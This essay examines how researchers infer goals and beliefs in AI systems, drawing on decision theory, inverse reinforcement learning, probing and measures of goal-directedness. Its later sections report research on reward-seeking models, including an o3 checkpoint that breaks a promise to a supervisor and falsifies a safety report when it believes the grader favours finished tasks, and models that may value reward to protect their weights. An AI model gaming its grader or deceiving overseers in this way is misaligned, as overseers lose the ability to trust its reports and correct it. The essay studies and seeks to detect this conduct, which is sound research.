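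Papineau answers a similar problem about people. Natural selection favoured our desires because they led to offspring, but what we want is warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream. The evidence is that we keep eating chocolate after learning that it does nothing for our reproductive success, while a creature that only wanted to pass on its genes would stop. We could try the same test on an AI system by telling it that two outcomes no longer go together and seeing which one it pursues. The CoinRun agent is poorly suited to this test because it may not even detect the coin in front of it, but a language model can at least process the information.

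### Does anything in a network do the work of a desire?

According to Papineau, our desires vary so that we produce different results at different times, and our beliefs vary so that we choose suitable means. The CoinRun agent earned reward for the same result on every level, so nothing in training favored a state that represents that result. Its tendency to run right could be spread across its weights without any activation representing "right" as a goal. It would then resemble the insects Papineau describes, which have fixed routines and can hardly adjust them to new information. We could still say that the agent steers right, but a researcher who searched its activations for a goal might find nothing.

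The agent does have a component that looks more like a desire. Its training algorithm uses an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come, and the critic is the more desire-like of the two. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor went through it anyway. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

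The critic is a poor candidate for a desire because it only helps to train the actor and has no part in choosing moves afterwards. Butlin's talk describes a better candidate in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One of AlphaGo's networks evaluates possible future positions during the game, and these evaluations affect which move the program makes.

In the earlier paper, Butlin decides whether a system has goals by looking at how it learned. Like Okasha, Butlin assigns functions to parts and goals to whole systems. A network that learns to label pictures receives the correct label for each one, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next. Training gives functions to the network's parts but no goal to the network. In reinforcement learning, actions affect what the system encounters later, and the learning rule credits them for later rewards, as in the corridor. The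 system comes to act as it does because of what its actions make possible, which is why Butlin thinks it has a goal. A network that learned to copy the same behaviour from labelled examples would not have one.

On this view, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals, but one that developers also reward for completing long tasks, where each action changes the model's next input, probably has goals.

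However, a goal in Butlin's sense is a standard set by the system's history, in this case greater reward over an episode. Butlin says the account doesn't describe what it is to have a goal in mind. The CoinRun agent has a goal in Butlin's sense and fails to achieve it whenever it runs past the coin. The account helps to say which systems have goals, but it doesn't identify the outcome that a particular system steers towards. Whether some models actually pursue reward is a separate question, for experiments.

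Language models that follow instructions are the most promising place to look for something like Papineau's desires. If a user asks a model for the cheapest flight and later for the fastest, the model has to produce different results, and some internal state has to track which result it is currently trying to produce. Such a state could have a fairly definite content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Ruth Millikan's suggestion that a new item can get its function from the mechanism that produced it. Suppose training favoured a mechanism because the states it formed led to whatever the user had asked for. Then a state it forms in response to "find the cheapest flight" has the function of leading to the cheapest flight, even if no training example mentioned flights. A goal that nobody asked for can't get its content this way, because there is no request for it to match.

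## Can beliefs and goals be inferred together?

As Papineau noted, a single equation with two unknowns has too many solutions. Two equations may have just one, even if each unknown depends on the other. If x = y + 1 and y = 5 − x, we need each number to calculate the other, but only x = 3 and y = 2 satisfy both equations, so the mutual dependence is harmless. It is a problem if the equations are x = y + 1 and y = x − 1, because the second repeats the first, and any two numbers work as long as x is one more than y.

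Interpretationists already infer contents and goals together, so the circularity argument has to show more than that each depends on the other. Interpretationists do face a problem if several combinations of beliefs and goals fit equally well. More evidence may decide between these combinations if they fit only the evidence gathered so far. But if they fit every fact there is, an interpretationist has to accept that the system's beliefs and goals are indeterminate.

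### Two commuters and an umbrella

Decision theorists usually connect beliefs with goals through expected utility. If P(s) is the probability a person gives to a state of the world *s*, and U(s, a) is how good they would find the result of doing *a* in that state, the expected utility of *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) U(s, a)

The theory predicts that people do whatever has the highest expected utility. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. For her, getting soaked has a utility of −10 and carrying an umbrella has a utility of −2. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of −3 and taking it has an expected utility of −2, so the theory predicts that she will take it.

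Ben thinks the chance of rain is 60%. He minds getting soaked half as much as Ana does. Carrying an umbrella hardly bothers him in the rain but bothers him a lot on a dry day.

| | Ana: rain (30%) | Ana: dry (70%) | Ana's total | Ben: rain (60%) | Ben: dry (40%) | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave umbrella | −10 | 0 | −3 | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| Take umbrella | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −3.5 | −2 |

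The totals are identical, and we can construct a Ben for almost any forecast. Take any probabilities P′ that give every possible state some chance, and set

U′(s, a) = U(s, a) P(s) / P′(s)

Then P′(s) U′(s, a) equals P(s) U(s, a) for every state and every act, so each act keeps its expected utility. Adding a taxi or a raincoat to the options won't distinguish Ana from Ben, because we can rescale Ana's utility for any new option in each state to get Ben's.

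If we require a given result to be equally good or bad whatever the weather, we exclude Ben, who minds carrying an umbrella more when it's dry. The rescaled value of carrying is the same in both states only if 0.3/P′(rain) = 0.7/P′(dry), which brings the chance of rain back to 30%. This requirement doesn't exclude Cal, who thinks rain is 60% likely and rates a soaking at −5 and carrying at −2 in any weather, so his totals are also −3 and −2. To tell Cal from Ana, we need an odder choice, such as one between getting soaked if it rains and having a bucket of water emptied over one's head if it doesn't. Ana would choose the rain (−3 against −7) and Cal the bucket (−2 against −3). With enough choices like this, only one set of probabilities remains.

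However, requiring utilities to stay the same in every state is an assumption about goals. Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* why no choice can justify it. If someone's choices fit utilities that stay the same in every state, they also fit rescaled utilities that vary between states.

The assumption can be ambiguous, even if it may look like common sense. Baccelli describes an example with two currencies, adapted here to dollars and euros. Someone is equally happy to win a dollar if a certain event happens or a dollar if it doesn't. A euro will be worth one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. If a dollar is equally valuable to this person either way, they think the event is 50% likely. If instead a euro is equally valuable to them either way, they think it is about 33% likely. We can't tell from their bets which currency to hold fixed.

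*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that economists' proposed solutions need data well beyond choices among acts. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) add data on what the person would prefer under a hypothetical set of probabilities. For example, we might ask Ana and Ben what they would do if rain had exactly a 50% chance. Because the probability is stipulated, we can infer their costs from their answers, and then infer their real forecasts from their real choices. This works only if they accept the stipulation and their costs stay the same.

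Beliefs are also easier to infer from choices if people can influence the state. Suppose Ana could seed the clouds and reduce the chance of rain to 20%. For Ben's costs to explain her choices in that case too, seeding would have to leave a 40% chance of rain and a 46% chance of dry weather, which don't add up to 100%. Their choices would therefore distinguish Ana from Ben, provided that seeding doesn't change how unpleasant a soaking is. According to Baccelli, many decision theorists think beliefs can be identified from choices only in cases like this. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that the problem is less severe for theories of choice other than expected utility.

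### Inferring rewards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same kind of reasoning to agents that act over many steps. An algorithm observes an agent's policy (the rule that takes it from situations to actions) and infers a reward function (how much the agent gains from each step). The usual methods assume that the agent knows how its environment works, so they only have to infer the reward function. Still, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data.

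In the corridor with a coin worth 10 at the end, the agent needed three steps to reach the coin, and each step of delay multiplied later rewards by 0.9. Suppose we make the coin worthless and instead penalise the agent for standing still, by 0.81 at the first position, 0.9 at the second and 1 at the third. We also penalise stepping backwards, by 1.71 from the second position and 1.9 from the third. Every course of action from the start now scores 8.1 less than before, so their ranking is unchanged. An agent that wants the coin would therefore behave identically to one that only dislikes standing still and stepping backwards.

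The recipe for such changes is called potential shaping. If γ is the multiplier for delay and Φ assigns any number we like to each situation, the new reward for going from *s* to *s′* is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, Φ is 8.1, 9 and 10 at the three positions and 0 at the end. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when we can turn one into the other by potential shaping, multiplying by a positive constant, and shifting reward among an action's possible results without changing the average.

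Many more reward functions have only their best policy in common. If an agent can have just one of two prizes and takes the one worth 10, we can't tell whether the other is worth 9 or 1. We can remove much of this ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. With the mouse, for example, we can move the cheese away from the corner.

These results assume the right model of how an agent gets from rewards to actions. One common model, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward that would follow if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards, and β controls how reliably the agent chooses better actions. Skalse and Abate found that this model can recover the right ranking of policies even if researchers use the wrong β. A model in which the agent always acts optimally tolerates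 no error in researchers' assumptions about how the agent chooses actions. Neither model guarantees the right answer if researchers are wrong about how the environment works or how heavily the agent discounts the future.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even an arbitrarily small error of this kind can lead to a very different reward function, though they had at first presumed that small errors would do little harm. Suppose the agent's multiplier for delay is 0.91 and the researcher assumes 0.90. Potential shaping with 0.90 doesn't change the researcher's predictions, so the researcher can't use the data to choose between different Φ. Under the agent's multiplier, though, each choice effectively adds a reward of −0.01Φ(s′) for reaching *s′*. If Φ is −10,000 at some square, the inferred reward function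 includes a bonus of 100 for going there, which may be far more than anything the agent actually gains.

This is a worst case, and a sensible algorithm might never choose such an extreme Φ. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the reward functions an algorithm may consider could help, but researchers would need to be sure that the true one is still included. That is an assumption about the agent's goals, like the requirement about the umbrella.

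### An agent of unknown competence

We often don't know how well an agent pursues its goals. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate observe that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and decision science. One response is to use the agent's behaviour to infer how it plans as well as what its goals are.

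In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, R) fits the agent's actual policy π if *p*(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce π. Even an investigator who knows the environment perfectly and can predict every action therefore learns nothing about the reward function without some assumption about the planner.

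A mouse that always runs to the cheese might want the cheese and plan well. It might instead want to avoid the cheese and always choose the worst way to do so. Its goal at each moment might be to make exactly the movement it makes. Or it might want nothing and run from habit.

Scientists usually choose between such rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for "wants the cheese and plans well" into one for "wants to avoid the cheese and plans as badly as possible", so the lengths are almost the same. The explanation from habit needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation that fits must also include. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect a sensible account of a person's preferences and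 biases to be longer than these absurd ones. Their argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and there is no settled definition of a reasonable one.

They conclude that an investigator needs "normative assumptions", such as a principle of charity, that observation can't supply. We can also reject the interpretation that the mouse is trying to avoid cheese just by defining a goal as an outcome that a system steers towards. That definition helps less when a system does something only some of the time. The maze agent that sometimes chose the cheese and sometimes the corner might be pursuing one goal imperfectly or two goals well. Similarly, a chess program that loses may be weak or may be trying to lose.

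### When the beliefs or the goals are given

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what observers can predict about an agent if they can assume a good deal about it. They suppose that the agent has a causal model of its surroundings and always does what this model predicts will bring the most utility. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people observe it, and that the observers can see how much utility it gets.

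Even this isn't always enough to predict what the agent will do somewhere new. In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make exactly the same predictions about ordinary patients. Then some patients start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure constant. In one model, treatment A works for these patients 20% of the time and treatment B 80%, while in the other, A works 80% of the time and B 40%. We can't tell which treatment the system will choose for these patients, however many ordinary patients we watch it treat.

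Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when observers can rule out at least one decision. Observers can do so more often if the agent's beliefs are also correct in other environments, such as ones where somebody has already fixed some of the relevant conditions. But they can rule out nothing if the utility they measure may be unrelated to the utility the agent is maximising, as when someone sees how much cheese the mouse gets but doesn't know whether it is after cheese. If the two utilities are closely correlated, observers can again set limits on what the agent will prefer, though wider ones.

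We can also infer beliefs from known goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-way relation between an environment, a goal and a policy. Planning finds a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from an environment and a policy, and the paper's method infers how the environment behaves from a policy and its goals.

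It applies to agents that accept a goal as part of their input. The agent must be reasonably good at achieving goals made up of several sub-goals. Its environment must be fully observable, have finitely many states and fixed rules, and allow the agent to get from any state to any other. The researcher gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a door in a maze opens on some fraction of attempts, and the agent can succeed either by opening it at most 30 times in 100 attempts or by opening it more than 30 times. A competent agent pursues whichever is more likely, and its first move shows which it has chosen. The researcher can vary the threshold of 30 to find where the agent switches, and so estimate how often the door opens.

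If P is the true probability of some result, and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, it is at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. For such an agent, with *n* = 101 and a door that opens half the time, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true probability. The researchers also tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

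The one exception is an agent that only ever pursues results of its next action. Even if it performs perfectly, its choices may carry no information about the probabilities, because they can be the same whether the door opens 10% of the time or 90%.

The theorem's procedure recovers how the environment actually behaves, which may not be how the agent believes it behaves. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, accurate or not, if we instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. This avoids the circularity of inferring beliefs and goals from each other, because the researcher assigns the goals rather than inferring them. But it works only if the agent adopts those goals. The maze agent has no input for a goal, so the researcher can't assign it one. A language model can follow instructions, but if it is secretly pursuing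 something else, the researcher will infer the wrong beliefs from its choices.

### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Finding beliefs and goals that fit a system's behaviour doesn't show that it has any. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts completely at random. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues therefore follow Dennett in asking how much a proposed goal helps to predict what a system does.

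In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row with cheese at one end. It sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. To find out what this goal predicts, the researchers consider every level of success a mouse could achieve. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. The best prediction here gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. They score it by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the score for guessing at random:

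(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as far from random, though MacDermott and colleagues explain how to make such scores negative. Multiplying the utilities by 2 doesn't change the score. If researchers don't know the goal, they can try a class of utility functions and use the one that best predicts the behaviour.

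The measure needs a causal model of the situation, including what the mouse can observe. A mouse might want the cheese but always believe the cheese is on the right. It would run right every time and find the cheese half the time. If the causal model treats the mouse as seeing the cheese, its score for pursuing cheese would be 0, even though cheese is all it wants. We would need to put the mistaken belief into the model before we could detect the goal. Two goals that always coincide also get the same score, as "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" would in the original training mazes.

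Rajcic and Søgaard offer several counterexamples. If there is no cheese, no strategy for getting it is better than any other, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. The same goes for a stone that craves cheese but can't move, and for a mouse that wants to reach a black hole and will end up there whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, which deals with most of these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed.

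MacDermott and colleagues also describe the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a mouse in a maze without cheese gives us no such evidence. The reply would be serious if the score instead measured how much the mouse wants cheese. The counterexamples do show that a low score may reflect the environment instead of the system, so a score of 0 is no reason to think that a system lacks a goal.

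Rajcic and Søgaard also give a harder example, in which two mice compete for the same cheese and each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, we need to know what the mouse believes about its rival, including what it thinks the rival believes about it. Game theory can sometimes find a solution, but the calculations soon become too large, and they require further assumptions about what each mouse knows. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure concerns the fit between a system and a model of it, not an objective property of the system. It may concern both, since how well a given causal model and goal predict the behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the question of which causal model to use remains open.

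### What the inside can add

Suppose a neural network decides whether to take the umbrella. We can't tell from its choices whether it resembles Ana or Ben, but we might be able to tell from its activations. If one unit has the value 0.3, another has the value 10, and a later layer multiplies them, then Ana's numbers, not Ben's, describe the processing.

To draw this conclusion, a researcher has to know which unit represents the probability of rain. That unit should change with the forecast but not with the price of the clothes that would get wet. It should also affect other decisions that depend on rain, such as whether to water the garden, and editing it should change all of them in a coordinated way. These tests don't require knowing how much weight the network gives to staying dry, but they do assume that beliefs respond to evidence and serve many goals, while goals stay much the same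 when the evidence changes.

The scale is also unknown. A unit could have the value 0.6 for a 30% chance of rain if the next layer halved it. A researcher could set the scale by comparing the unit's values with how often it actually rains, which assumes that the network's beliefs are roughly accurate. Another way is to look for matching states for "rain" and "dry" and require their probabilities to add up to 100%.

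The network may also have no separate states for probability and utility. Training might have given it only their products, −3 for leaving the umbrella and −2 for taking it. Ana's numbers and Ben's would then describe its processing equally well, and examining its internal states would not help us choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's sign ambiguity, in which reversing both the goal and the planner leaves behavior unchanged, can remain even after we inspect a system's internals. If a network scores each move and makes the one with the highest score, we naturally say that a high score marks a move as good. We could also say that it marks the move as bad and that the network always chooses the worst move. Both descriptions fit the same mechanism. To choose between them, we need an assumption that links goals to what a system selects, though it can be much weaker than assuming that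 the system plans well.

Richens and colleagues also argue that expecting an agent to act sensibly after someone edits its supposed representation of the world comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model, so using such edits to prove that it has one risks circular reasoning. This warning applies to anyone who takes the sensible response for granted. In the Othello experiments, however, the researchers tested for that response by editing the model's representation of the board, and the predicted moves might not have changed.

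Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks can pursue the same goal in so many ways that goals leave no common trace in the weights. But the probes had only the raw weights, with no information about what the networks did with any input. The networks also only sorted data points into classes, so on Butlin's view they had no goals. The experiment is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector, but it gives much less reason to doubt what researchers can learn about one agent by studying its activations and behaviour together.

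Assigning goals to an agent could make it easier to infer its beliefs and goals together. A researcher could first tell the agent to fetch various objects in a maze, and find the internal states that track where each object is. If the agent later ignored the cheese when it hadn't been told to fetch anything, the researcher could use those states to check whether it had registered where the cheese was. This would distinguish a mistaken agent from one that isn't after cheese, as long as the states have the same contents with or without an assigned goal. On Papineau's theory, beliefs get their contents from the desires they serve, so the contents might not stay the same.

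## What goal-detection experiments assume about content

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment that comes close to this plan. Researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a maze drawn in text characters and had it choose one move at a time. They marked the goal square in the prompt and told the model to get there in as few steps as possible. So they assigned the goal before using the model's activations to work out what it believed about the maze.

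Step 1 of the circularity argument is that finding a goal inside a system requires reading the content of its states. We can see how far this holds in practice by asking what content researchers assign to those states in each experiment, on what grounds, and what they would have concluded if they had assumed a different goal.

### A language model in a maze

The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense layouts without loops. For each square, a probe received the model's activations and the square's coordinates, and classified the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A nonlinear probe classified roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly, depending on maze size, while a linear probe never did better than about 39%.

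The decoded maps were blurry. In the largest mazes, the probe labeled 87% of the true goal squares as goals, but only 7% of the squares it labeled as goals were right, so a typical map had about a dozen goals. To get a single position, the researchers took the square with the highest probability. According to the slides for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, that square was exactly right about 80% of the time in the smallest mazes and at most 40% in the largest, where it was less than two squares off on average.

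The researchers then checked the model's moves against the decoded map, where an average of 82.5% were optimal. Of the moves that were mistakes in the true maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

These contents are assigned based on the information the model's activations carry about the maze. The probe was trained on labels that describe the true maze, so a decoded map can be wrong either because the model has a false belief or because the probe misread a true one. The conclusion about the model's failures requires that the error come from a false belief.

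### Does the decoded map explain the mistakes?

The model's moves fit the true maze slightly better than they fit the decoded map. About 87% were optimal in the true maze. The researchers also counted how many of the moves that look wrong on the decoded map were right in the true maze.

| | 7-by-7 mazes | 15-by-15 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves optimal in the true maze | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| Moves optimal on the decoded map | 90.1% | 78.5% |
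| Mistakes in the true maze that are optimal on the decoded map | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistakes on the decoded map that are optimal in the true maze | 86.6% | 61.1% |

In the small mazes, most disagreements between the two maps look like probe errors, since the model's moves fit where things actually were. In the large mazes, neither map is better at explaining the other's mistakes.

Some of the agreement could also be coincidence. If the goal is above and to the right of the agent on an open floor, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random move has a 50% chance of being right. In a corridor there are only two ways to go, so when the model goes the wrong way, a map with the goal in an arbitrary place would often make that move correct. The decoded goal is usually near the true one, which makes such coincidences rarer, but the researchers report no baseline to show how rare. Their results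 by wall density are consistent with coincidence. In mazes with few walls, where several moves are often optimal, 88.4% of the model's mistakes were optimal on the decoded map. In the densest mazes, where the model made the most mistakes, 37.4% were.

A simple, useful control would be to take the true maze, shift the agent and the goal in random directions by as much as the probe typically does, and calculate what share of the model's mistakes become optimal. If that share were also about 58%, reading the activations would have added nothing to the explanation.

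The researchers also tried allowing up to ten candidate positions each for the agent and the goal, which gives up to 100 combinations. The moves then fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true maze, which the researchers take as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it suits at least one combination, adding candidates can only raise the score. For example, if some combinations put the goal to the agent's left and others to its right, moves in both directions count as optimal. A stricter test would weight the combinations by their probabilities and count only the move that is best on average.

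Activation patching gave little evidence that the model uses the states the probe reads. The researchers paired mazes in which a different position for the agent or the goal changed the best move, and replaced activations from one maze with those from the other. The model's move never changed in the 456 runs that patched a single layer. Patching every layer at once changed the move, but replacing every layer's activations for the whole drawing of the maze is nearly the same as giving the model the other maze, so this is weak evidence about which states carry the belief. The information may be spread over many layers, as the researchers suggest, so that the model can recover it when one layer changes. By Harding's criteria, the experiment shows that the activations carry information about the maze, but not yet that the model uses it in the form the probe found.

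### A key that opens nothing

None of the probe's labels describes the model's goal, so the researchers could have decoded the same maps whatever goal they assumed. But their diagnosis of the mistakes does depend on the goal.

In some mazes, the researchers placed a key that had no use. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. They treat the key as a distraction, which assumes that the model's goal is the one in the prompt.

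If the model's goal were instead to collect any keys on the way, many of the same moves would still be good. The model might also want only to reach the goal square but believe it will need the key, because the prompt explained how keys open doors. A perfectly decoded map of the walls, the agent and the goal would fit all of these interpretations. To choose between them, researchers could probe for whether the model represents a locked door, or tell it that keys are worthless and see whether it still takes detours to collect them.

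The same activations also carry information about what the model will do next. A probe that read them just before the answer predicted the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its labels came from the moves the model went on to make, so it needed no assumption about goals. But a plan such as "up, then right" can serve many goals. Accuracy was also low for longer plans, and the best probe predicted the whole sequence through the fifth move only about 7% of the time.

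### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can try to set a model's beliefs instead of reading them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test whether a language model's goal is to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. A model with that goal and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their behaviour can differ only if they believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

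The researchers created such beliefs by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may not believe the description, or may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with users against a stated grader preference because it thought graders would reward it for doing so. Someone who saw only the choice would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's goal.

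Changing a single belief was not enough to identify a model's goal. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, over longer loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may want a high score, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After they fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional European law that required comprehensions, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities all changed their behaviour by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described.

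The contrastive design prevents this by setting two beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If p₁ is how often the first copy writes comprehensions and p₂ is how often the second does, the researchers measure

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

The gap is positive if the model favors the grader and negative if it favors users. If the model just tends to write comprehensions regardless of either, both copies write them equally often and the gap is zero.

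Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that insists on honesty, or the other way round. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. On the scale above, the gap grows from about 0.7 for the early version to about 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a safety report, showed the same pattern.

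The results depend heavily on which authorities the researchers compare. In tests of coding style, the gap between the grader and every other authority grew during training, while the gaps among users, the leadership and European law changed comparatively little. If the researchers had considered only users and the leadership as possible objects of the model's loyalty, they would have missed almost all of this change.

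### What the contrast leaves open

This method gives evidence about goals without reading any activations, but it still assigns contents, because the researchers take the fine-tuned model to believe what the documents say. They checked this by asking which authority prefers what. The models they had built for validation usually answered correctly, though in the worst case only 27% of the time. The researchers argue that in such cases the model had learned the fact but tended to mention a different authority.

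Even so, a belief that doesn't come to mind can't influence a choice. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalls that the grader prefers single quotation marks but doesn't recall that the leadership prefers double ones. Only the grader's preference enters its reasoning, so it isn't choosing the grader over the leadership. A model that failed to recall the leadership's preferences more often than the grader's would show a positive gap even if it had no particular loyalty to graders. Højmark and colleagues examined several such alternative explanations for the gap's growth during training and found none adequate.

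The method also assumes that fine-tuning changes the intended beliefs without changing the goals. The promise test results didn't quite fit this assumption. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before fine-tuning, probably because documents about honesty make a model think about honesty. In the late version, learning that the grader rewards finished tasks left the rate roughly unchanged, and nearly all of the gap between the two copies came from the one that learned the opposite. We would expect this if the late version already assumed that its grader rewarded finished tasks.

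A positive gap doesn't show whether the model values reward for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as a grader is present and its scores have consequences. Another pair of beliefs might distinguish them. Researchers could teach one copy that its scores affect future training, and another that developers record the scores but never use them. A model that values high scores for themselves would pursue them in either case, while one that values them only as a way to protect its weights would have no reason to pursue the unused scores. The second belief is so far from a model's experience, though, that training might not instill it.

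### Looking inside without reading contents

It is possible to examine activations for signs of goals without deciding what the activations represent. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that an agent has to look ahead if only a few situations bring it any reward. They measure how goal-directed a policy π is by the ratio

G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | dense rewards)

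The numerator is the probability of getting this policy by choosing a few situations at random, attaching rewards to them and finding a nearly optimal policy. The denominator is the same probability when every situation has a random reward.

To apply the idea to language models, they fine-tuned copies of the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 on maths problems. The loss depended on one randomly chosen piece of each text for some copies and on the whole text for others. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups using their activations. It also correctly ordered copies trained on a different collection of problems, placing those whose loss depended on ten pieces of each text between the one-piece and whole-text copies.

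This is a partial exception to step 1, since nobody had to interpret an activation. But the classifier estimates only how goal-directed a model is, not what its goal is. Even the estimate isn't clearly measuring goal-directedness. A loss based on one piece of text gives a model much less to learn from, so the classifier may have detected how much fine-tuning had changed the model. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such classifiers learn from supposed examples of goal-directed systems without an exact criterion for goal-directedness, which makes it hard to check whether they have learned the right thing.

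A researcher could try to identify an agent's goal from the information it keeps. A mouse that heads for cheese has to represent where the cheese is. If probes can find the position of the cheese in the later layers of its network, but not the position of a red gem, then cheese seems the more likely goal. This method infers a goal from descriptive contents, and the researcher needs a list of possible targets to begin with. It can't distinguish seeking from avoiding, since a mouse that avoids cheese also has to represent the cheese's position. It would also miss a goal like reaching the top-right corner, because the corner is in the same place in every maze and no activation has to vary with it.

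Højmark and colleagues describe a more sophisticated case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Fable 5. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether a training environment was easy to cheat in. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model seems to use information about graders. A model whose goal is high scores would do worse without this information, but so would a model whose goal is to do its tasks properly and which uses the grader as evidence of what they require.

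### Is there a fact to find?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers will find goals by looking inside networks. Using probes on a network's raw weights, they could not identify which of two tasks it had learned. A researcher could easily have found out by giving the network labelled points from both tasks and checking which ones it classified correctly.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. Defenders of teleosemantics can agree, since they too hold that a state's content depends on its history and surroundings. It doesn't follow that the state has no definite content. Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments cites a 2024 study in which brain cells in mice tracked progress through a task, whatever the goal was. This is more troubling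 for goal detection, because an animal may be plainly goal-directed without any state that represents the goal. A search for such a state will then fail even if the researcher has the right theory of content.

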